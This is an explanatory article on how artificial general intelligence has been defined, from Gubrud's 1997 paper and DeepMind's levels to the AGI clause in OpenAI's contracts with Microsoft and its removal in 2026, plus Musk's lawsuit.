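# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and who decides that it has been reached

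## What artificial general intelligence means and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level or better ability across a wide range of tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from older AI systems, which mostly had one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Definitions share little beyond this. *AGI*, an overview from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says the term commonly refers to a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but notes that definitions vary.

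The variation in definitions matters because people already make claims about AGI. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists think that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have already reached AGI. Others disagree, and it is often hard to tell whether the dispute is about what the programs can do or about what "AGI" means.

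### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland. He argued that new technologies, including AGI, could set off an unstable arms race. By AGI he meant machines that match or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise take a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems only had to be able to replace people, and did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

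Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". That title was bound to annoy other researchers by implying that their AI was not real, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he did not love the term, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

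The book's definition differs a good deal from Gubrud's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes it as describing systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they came into being. The definition does not mention human performance, factories or aircraft. Its main requirements are learning and autonomy, which Gubrud barely addressed.

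Goertzel then helped build a research field around the name. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 revealed that many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the appeal to Scientific American. She said that after successes like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's work.

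Companies later adopted AGI as a goal. OpenAI did so in its 2018 charter, which tied AGI to economically valuable work, and METR lists Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the others that have said they intend to build it.

### What the definitions mix together

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody calls it AGI. The reasons are a fair guide to what definitions of AGI are about.

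Its performance is superhuman, but its breadth is tiny. Performance and breadth are independent, and the same contrast appears in far more impressive machines. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises DeepMind's scheme of levels, in which the Go-playing program AlphaGo ranks near the top for performance but still counts as narrow. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to a plain split between "narrow" and "general" and proposed five grades instead. The fourth grade covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. Many arguments about whether AGI has arrived concern the difference between those two grades.

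The calculator also never learns. Xu (2024) argues in *What is Meant by AGI?* that this alone makes it unintelligent, because intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills, and a calculator has a skill but cannot acquire new ones. Xu adds that people confuse two senses of "general", which can mean able to do many tasks or able to do tasks that the developers did not plan for. A system could be general in the first sense without learning anything, if programmers told it how to do each task. Xu requires both kinds of generality. Whether present systems meet this requirement is an open question, since many of them, as Burnell and colleagues note, learn only during training or within a single input, and do not keep accumulating knowledge and skills in use.

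A definition must also settle how much autonomy it requires. Some definitions require a system to pursue a goal by itself over a long period, while others count anything a skilled user can get it to do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that performance-based definitions usually don't specify which standard they use.

The remaining dimension is physical action. Whether an AGI must be able to act physically, such as by picking up an object, is one of the older disputes.

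Most definitions also deliberately leave out whether a system is conscious and how it works. Gubrud had already set consciousness aside, and Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

The performance dimension also separates AGI from artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than the best humans across all or nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its sample, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. (You cannot hold a conversation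 with the scientific community.)

The distinction is clear in theory, but in practice it may be hard to find a system that matches human intelligence without surpassing it. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people from the start, because it would also work without tiring, have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and be copyable without twenty years of schooling. He expected AI to bypass human equivalence altogether. Definitions that set the bar for AGI at the level of top experts also narrow the gap by raising its lower end.

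### How "any task" became "any task at a computer"

Of these dimensions, physical action has shifted the most. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Gubrud wanted machines that could run mines and fly aircraft. As late as 2010 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asked whether a computer could go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee, a challenge now known as the coffee test.

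Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers could do difficult mathematics long before most robots could fold laundry. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling with objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR similarly uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

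The change also shows in a small way in how people quote Gubrud. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", so "any phase of operations" no longer brings a factory to mind. The narrowing is incomplete, though, because their own list of abilities still includes controlling a body or robotic actuators.

The narrower meaning can be defended, because work at a computer is a large part of the economy and a machine that could do all of it would matter enormously even if it couldn't make coffee. But the narrower meaning makes AGI easier to reach, and the word may mean something very different in a forecast from 1970 than in one from 2026.

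### Turning a definition into a test

Nobody can check whether a system "rivals the human brain" without first deciding what that means. An operational definition is a test or measurement, specified in advance, that returns yes, no or a score for a given system. The coffee test is nearly operational, but it does not specify how many homes the machine must visit, how long it may take, or whether somebody may help it over the phone. Every operational definition must settle which tasks count, which humans serve as the comparison, what level is enough, what help the system may have, and who runs the test. Burnell and colleagues address each of these explicitly.

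They want tasks spread across ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and they want the tasks kept private, because a system that has already seen the answers proves little by repeating them. The choice of tasks can decide the verdict by itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a performance is only as general as the set of tasks used to test it, and that the party making the claim usually picks the set. Using human exams does not solve this. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do a range of other things too, but Mitchell argues that we can infer much less about a machine from the same score.

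For the comparison group, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult", and METR's usage implies experts in each field. These standards are very different. If the task is translating a contract from Hungarian into Portuguese, the median adult cannot do it at all, so even a poor translation beats most of the sample, but the median professional translator is much harder to beat.

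A definition must also set a level of performance. Burnell and colleagues would plot where a system falls in the human distribution for each of ten faculties. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from the second result, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, whatever its strengths in the others.

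A definition must also settle what help a system may use, a choice that newcomers tend to overlook. A modern AI system is a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together, because that is what people will use. They concede the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test. For example, a quiz on historical events no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they say, the human participants must get the same tools as the system.

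*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. When a developer chooses the benchmark for its own system, it both sets the standard and certifies that the system meets it, though this does not show that the result is false.

### What makes one definition better than another

Two definitions can both be testable and still give opposite answers, so a reader needs some way to compare them. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) offers four criteria for doing so. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, took them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 for the concept of probability. They apply to what Wang calls a working definition, which is a proposal for how to use a word, rather than to a dictionary definition, which records how people already use it.

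- It should stay close to common usage. A definition of intelligence that an average human being failed would be about something else, and so would one that let in a program for sorting or arithmetic. It also must not be so tied to human traits that no machine could ever qualify.
- It should draw a sharp boundary. Defining intelligence through "mind" or "thinking" only moves the vagueness to another word.
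- It should be fruitful for research, which means that it tells people what to build and what they can ignore.
- It should be simple, because simple concepts are easier to use.

Wang treats each of these criteria as a matter of degree and expects them to conflict. The coffee test is simple and fairly sharp, but a kitchen robot that could only make coffee would pass it, and such a robot is far from what people mean by general intelligence. Gubrud's definition is close to what people mean, but its phrase "essentially any phase" gives a judge very little guidance. Wang accepts that how much weight to give each criterion is a subjective choice. He prefers to define intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes learning central.

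Wang wrote about intelligence in general, but the criteria apply fairly easily to AGI and are still in use. Chen (2026) applies the same four criteria to six definitions of intelligence. The criteria do reflect a researcher's priorities. Someone drafting a contract or a law would care far more about a sharp boundary than about fruitful research, and might accept an inelegant definition to get one.

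### Three families of definition

A system might do everything a person can do at a screen, but have no body and have learned its abilities from data and goals that people chose. Whether it counts as AGI depends on which of three families of definitions is used.

Under a capability-threshold definition, a system counts as AGI if it performs well enough on stated tasks, regardless of how it does them. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, uses the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people, and a score of 100% means AGI. The best argument for such definitions is that if a system does expert-level work across most paid cognitive jobs, any further requirement can seem metaphysical rather than practical.

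Other definitions require a system that learns or trains without human intervention. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an intermediate level at which AI can replace people in many tasks but still takes human effort to create. It reserves its top level for a system that, given a goal, can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". People contribute data, labels, rewards, algorithms, supervision and evaluation, so a definition that rules out human intervention must specify which of these it excludes. Even the system at the survey's top level has to be given a goal.

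The remaining family of definitions requires embodiment, a body through which the system senses and acts on the physical world, and so roughly keeps the older, wider meaning of the term. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels modeled on those for self-driving cars, starting with a machine that assists with a limited set of elementary tasks. It places the robots of 2025 between the first and second levels.

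## OpenAI's definition by economic work and its contract with Microsoft

The best-known capability threshold comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In 2019, OpenAI signed a contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived.

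### How to count "most" work

People pay for work because they want it done, so a system that met the definition would matter whatever one thinks about the nature of intelligence. Memorising exam answers would also not be enough to meet it. But the definition is hard to apply, because "most" requires a count and the charter doesn't specify what to count.

In an invented economy of 100 workers, 30 are software engineers paid $120,000 a year, 20 are office administrators paid $50,000 and 50 are care workers paid $40,000. Each occupation consists of ten tasks. A new AI system outperforms the engineers at all ten of their tasks. It outperforms the administrators at eight, but cannot calm angry visitors or settle quarrels between colleagues. It outperforms the care workers at only two, keeping records and planning visits.

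| What "most" counts | What the system wins | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 of 30 (67%) | Yes |
| Workers whose whole job it does better | 30 of 100 (30%) | No |
| The same workers, leaving out care work as physical | 30 of 50 (60%) | Yes |
| Wages for the jobs it does better | $3.6 million of $6.6 million (55%) | Yes |
| The same wages, after engineers' pay falls to $40,000 | $1.2 million of $4.2 million (29%) | No |

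The system's abilities are the same in every row. Counting tasks flatters it, because the two tasks it can't do for the administrators may be the reason that employers still need administrators. Counting whole jobs errs in the other direction, since one stubborn task, however small, keeps an entire occupation out of the tally. (Some surveys that ask experts when AGI will arrive use occupations as their unit.)

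The oddest case is the last row, in which employers switch to the AI system and engineers' pay falls by two thirds. Engineering is then a smaller part of the economy by value, so the work at which the system outperforms people no longer accounts for most wages, and the system stops counting as AGI because of its own success. The charter could prevent this by fixing wages at their level before the system came out, much as statisticians hold prices constant when they measure growth, but it has no such provision.

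The result in the third row depends on physical work, which the charter does not exclude. Nursing, plumbing and cooking are all economically valuable, but people often read the definition as though it covered only desk work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as an AI system capable of performing "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. This paraphrase adds "cognitive", replaces work with tasks, counts matching humans as enough and drops the requirement of high autonomy. Each change makes AGI easier to reach.

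It is also unclear whether a system has to do the work or only be able to do it. An AI system might prepare better tax returns than accountants do while the law still requires an accountant's signature, or while most firms have not yet bought it. If ability is enough, AGI could arrive years before it shows up in employment figures. OpenAI has leaned towards ability at least once, in a court filing of April 2025 that described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025). That phrase leaves out economic work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses different wording again, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

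Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would rather judge AI by its effect on the economy and argues that the real test would be 10 percent annual growth in global GDP, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. That test is far harder to meet than the charter's, if the charter is read as describing what a system is able to do. It is also slower, because a system must spread through the economy before anyone can measure its effect.

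### The 2019 contract: OpenAI's board decides

In a term sheet from August 2018, OpenAI advised investors to invest "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). The following July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider.

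The announcement contained an early sign of what became known as the AGI clause. OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

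The contract uses the charter's phrase but changes "systems" to "a system". This makes it stricter, because one system has to cover most of the work. Under the charter's wording, someone could argue that a collection of specialised programs, such as one for law and one for accounting, adds up to AGI. The contract is no clearer than the charter about how to count the work.

Because the definition is so loose, a great deal depends on who applies it. VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI, the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". An AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The IP (intellectual property) licenses cover the right to use OpenAI's models and the methods behind them.

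If OpenAI's board had declared that AGI had been reached, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft and offered it elsewhere. Until then, Microsoft's licence covered each new model, and OpenAI kept receiving Microsoft's money and computers. Siegler, a technology writer, calls the board's power to decide a huge conflict of interest, but there is also a case for it. The Decoder describes the clause's original purpose as keeping a potentially world-changing technology from landing with a single profit-driven company, and OpenAI states in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. That duty gave the board, unlike an outside arbitrator, a reason to hold the power. The board might still have used it to get better terms from Microsoft instead.

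Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI's own wording excluded only AGI from the licence, so Microsoft would have kept the earlier models. The Decoder describes a broader right to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a claim from an unnamed source of The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that source was right, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity for some years after a decision that AGI had been reached, but kept its access.

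### The 2023 addition: about $100 billion in profits

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the two companies added a financial test to the contract. The public learned of the test in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

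The definition required the ability to generate $100 billion, so a company that was losing money could, in principle, have passed. The Information's later reporting, which The Decoder also covered, confirms this as far as press reports can. Under a test called "Sufficient AGI", OpenAI's board had to determine that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits, but the AI did not have to generate them. Futurism gives the same account. The maximum for Microsoft alone was $92 billion in 2023, and it later rose. Many readers had thought that OpenAI had to earn $100 billion first. The Decoder had earlier reported that the systems "need to generate" the returns, and reasoned that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

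The reports are less consistent about how the financial test related to the older definition. In the December 2024 account the test reads like an extra condition for AGI, but in the later one it looks more like a separate trigger with its own name and consequence, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights.

The sum was tied to OpenAI's cap on how much its early investors could receive. The threshold was the point at which its technology could earn enough to pay them in full. This is a peculiar way to define intelligence, but it makes sense in a contract, because Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights only once OpenAI had technology good enough to repay it. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison also quotes, imagined OpenAI handing investors a check for their capped return, telling them "bye" and going back to working for humanity.

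OpenAI's board still decided whether AGI had been reached, but Microsoft had to approve the method. This mattered because nobody can observe a capability to earn $100 billion. Somebody has to forecast it using assumptions about prices, costs and competitors, and Microsoft could reject a method whose assumptions it disliked. A finding that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and allowed OpenAI to sell through other cloud companies.

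Futurism also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. In the invented economy above, outperforming the engineers would satisfy the 2019 definition if work were measured by wages. A real economy includes a great deal of paid work besides programming, so a coding agent alone would have been weak evidence of AGI under that definition. It might have been stronger evidence under a test of potential profits, which need not come from many kinds of work.

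Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* states the main objection to the financial test in its title. Profits depend on markets as well as on ability. A company with a mediocre system and no competitors could make $100 billion. Two companies with equally capable systems might undercut each other until neither made much, and a laboratory that gave its system away would make nothing. The test could therefore count a narrow product as AGI and exclude a machine that could do any job in the economy.

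The best reply is that accountants can audit profits. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake need a test whose result neither can easily manipulate, and a figure in audited accounts is much harder to dispute than "most economically valuable work". Such a test is somewhat further from what people mean by AGI but has a sharp boundary, a trade-off that Wang's criteria for definitions allow. But this reply only supports a test of profits already earned, and the reported test was of profits that a system could earn. An auditor can check a forecast's arithmetic and judge whether its assumptions are plausible, but cannot confirm that the profits would be earned. The reported test was therefore still open to the objection about markets, and it lacked most of the auditability that might have made up for that weakness.

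### October 2025: an expert panel verifies

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's consent, but Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed. The Decoder reports that Microsoft withheld its approval as leverage, that OpenAI refused to drop the clause, and that negotiators considered replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold. According to Fortune, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI was worried about a deadline, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* says it could have lost up to $10 billion by not converting before the new year.

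Neither chief executive seemed to think highly of AGI as a concept, even as they negotiated over it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had said in February that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking".

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the new agreement on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models from after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". So a yes no longer threatened Microsoft's access to the technology itself. It still had several consequences:

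- Microsoft's exclusive IP rights would end, along with the exclusive position of Azure, its cloud service, as the place where other companies' software could connect to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the share as roughly 20%.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030.

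OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from a finding that AGI had been reached, while Microsoft stood to lose. The revenue share is the clearest example, because under the published terms it would continue indefinitely unless OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed.

The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. The earlier contract had barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder's account of a Wall Street Journal report. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before AGI was declared, the new terms limited the computing power behind its models, though the limits were well above what leading systems then used.

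The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but under the published terms it could not start the process itself. The terms also did not specify who would sit on the panel, how it would work or which definition it would apply. Siegler asked who the members would be, and Transformer found the other two points unclear. Siegler also doubted that experts could define something that the rest of the world could not, though he thought the decision was now better structured. He seems right on both points. An independent panel addresses bias, which the old arrangement had plenty of, but it does not settle what to measure. In the invented economy above, five honest experts could disagree about the same system because some counted jobs and others counted wages.

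### February 2026: the same definition, and Amazon's milestone

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that none of this changed their arrangement, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached. OpenAI would still declare AGI, the panel would still verify the declaration, and Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. What the companies stood to gain from a positive or negative finding had not changed since October. The companies did not quote the definition. The 2019 wording that came out at trial showed the contract's original definition, but not whether the February statement also covered the financial test from 2023.

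Amazon's investment raised the possibility of a second contract that depended on AGI. Before the deal, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* repeated the report but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Amazon later confirmed both the initial and the further amount.

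The condition is harder to confirm. GeekWire examined Amazon's filings and found that either a listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. The second would give Amazon five business days to pay, but its definition is redacted. Amazon may also buy the shares at any time. Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, a much less established source, says Altman denied the reported trigger. The filings confirm a secret milestone worth up to $35 billion to OpenAI, but they don't show that the milestone is AGI or who would decide that OpenAI had reached it.

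### April 2026: the clause disappears

The AGI clause ended after a dispute about cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, Microsoft feared that this would breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella personally negotiated a new agreement.

OpenAI (2026) announced a revised agreement with Microsoft on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, that share had been 20 percent of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

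The announcement states that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but it doesn't contain the term AGI. Willison interprets those words as the end of the clause, and The Decoder reports that the clause was removed. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel to judge whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has.

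Nobody decides whether AGI has been reached, because the decision has no effect under the published terms. OpenAI can no longer avoid a payment by declaring AGI, so Microsoft no longer has to dispute a declaration to keep one. Microsoft gave up an exclusivity that might have lasted for years in return for a licence with a fixed end date. OpenAI gave up the chance to end the revenue share early and can now choose its cloud providers. Microsoft's licence did not depend on the statement that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later made about the model GPT-6 Astra.

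OpenAI's *Our structure* also no longer assigns anyone to determine, for the company's own purposes, when it has attained AGI. It describes how the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that new principles from Altman dealt less with a future AGI and more with present concerns than the charter did.

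### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, tried to have a court decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, rather than leave the decision to OpenAI and Microsoft. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that his first lawsuit asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". Musk wanted this ruling because the contract excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, and so would exclude GPT-4. A later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, repeated the request and extended it to GPT-4T, GPT-4o and other next-generation models.

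OpenAI and the other defendants denied that any of these models was AGI. OpenAI stood to gain in its dealings with Microsoft from declaring AGI at a time of its choosing, but to defend itself against Musk it had to argue that AGI had not yet arrived. The denial was the stronger case under the contract's wording. GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, which falls short of "highly autonomous". Musk would also have had to show that it outperformed people at most paid work, including physical work unless the court interpreted the definition to exclude it.

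The court never reached those questions, and the trial ended without the ruling Musk had sought on whether GPT-4 was AGI. It opened in Oakland, California, the same week the AGI clause ended, and concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

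## Thresholds of cognitive ability in DeepMind's levels and the psychometric score

Under OpenAI's charter, whether a machine counts as AGI depends on the labour market, so the answer can change when wages do. Other researchers would test a machine's mental abilities directly and compare the results with people's. Google DeepMind proposed a scheme of levels in 2023, and in 2025 a group of 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a score from 0% to 100%.

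### Performance and breadth in DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier ways of describing AGI or something close to it. One is a test by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Another is the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI, because they could handle so many topics and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential, but argue that mathematics should not count towards a program's breadth if the program does it unreliably. They therefore rate breadth and performance separately.

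| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
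| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The examples date from the paper's first version and a 2024 revision. The percentiles are relative to adults who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

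This choice of comparison group makes the levels much harder to reach. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 adults in a town can read music, and that a system reads it better than 40 of them. The system is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, which is below Competent. If it were compared with all 1,000 adults, it would outperform 940 of them, including the 900 who can't read music, and would rank as Expert.

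A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some. The word "most" is imprecise here too, though it applies to cognitive tasks rather than paid work. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

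The scheme has no single threshold at which AGI begins. By its labels, ChatGPT was an "Emerging AGI" in 2023, but Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI". The levels help clarify disputes, because someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it is decades away may agree about everything ChatGPT could do and disagree only about which level should count as AGI. They are less useful for anyone who needs a yes or no, and the label "Emerging AGI" is easy to misquote.

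### Why physical tasks and autonomy are separate

Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. Most of the definitions they reviewed concern non-physical tasks, and robots lagged behind software. They leave open whether a machine needs a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. If it does, giving a machine a body would be a step toward AGI, though the definition still wouldn't require one.

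DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" requires a general system to have metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage its own thinking. The system must be able to learn new skills and to tell when it should ask a person for help. The paper argues that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, so a system that cannot learn will eventually meet an ordinary task it cannot do.

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues give it a scale of its own, which describes how people work with a system:

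- At level 0, people do everything themselves.
- At level 1, AI is a tool for minor parts of a task, such as checking grammar.
- At level 2, it is a consultant with a substantial role, but only when somebody calls on it.
- At level 3, it is an equal collaborator.
- At level 4, it takes the lead as an expert, and people give guidance or do parts of the task.
- At level 5, it is an agent that works by itself.

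More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. A firm could own an Expert AGI and use it only to proofread letters. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor will want a car that the student has to drive. The choice also affects risk. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills they no longer practise, and an AI acting as an agent may pursue the wrong goal.

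Working alone for a month is arguably a demanding ability in itself. DeepMind's scheme can count the skills involved, such as noticing when a plan has failed, under metacognition. Its separate autonomy scale covers only how much independence people give the system. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" could refer to either the ability or the independence.

### The chatbots of 2023 and the missing test

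In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programming. The chatbots were only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy, which put them at Level 1 overall.

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that firm ones would need a standardised benchmark, which they did not propose. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their own rule requires it to beat 90% of adults who can draw, which is a much higher bar. They add that ordinary users struggled to get the best results out of it, so in practice it may have been only Competent.

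Morris and colleagues say that a benchmark should favour tasks that people value in real life over tasks that are easy to score, and that testers should keep adding new ones because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. A pass is always provisional because testers may later find such a failure, though Morris and colleagues think that the undiscovered failures would at some point be too unusual to matter.

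DeepMind addressed the problem again in March 2026, when Burnell, Morris and colleagues proposed ranking systems against a sample of people in ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

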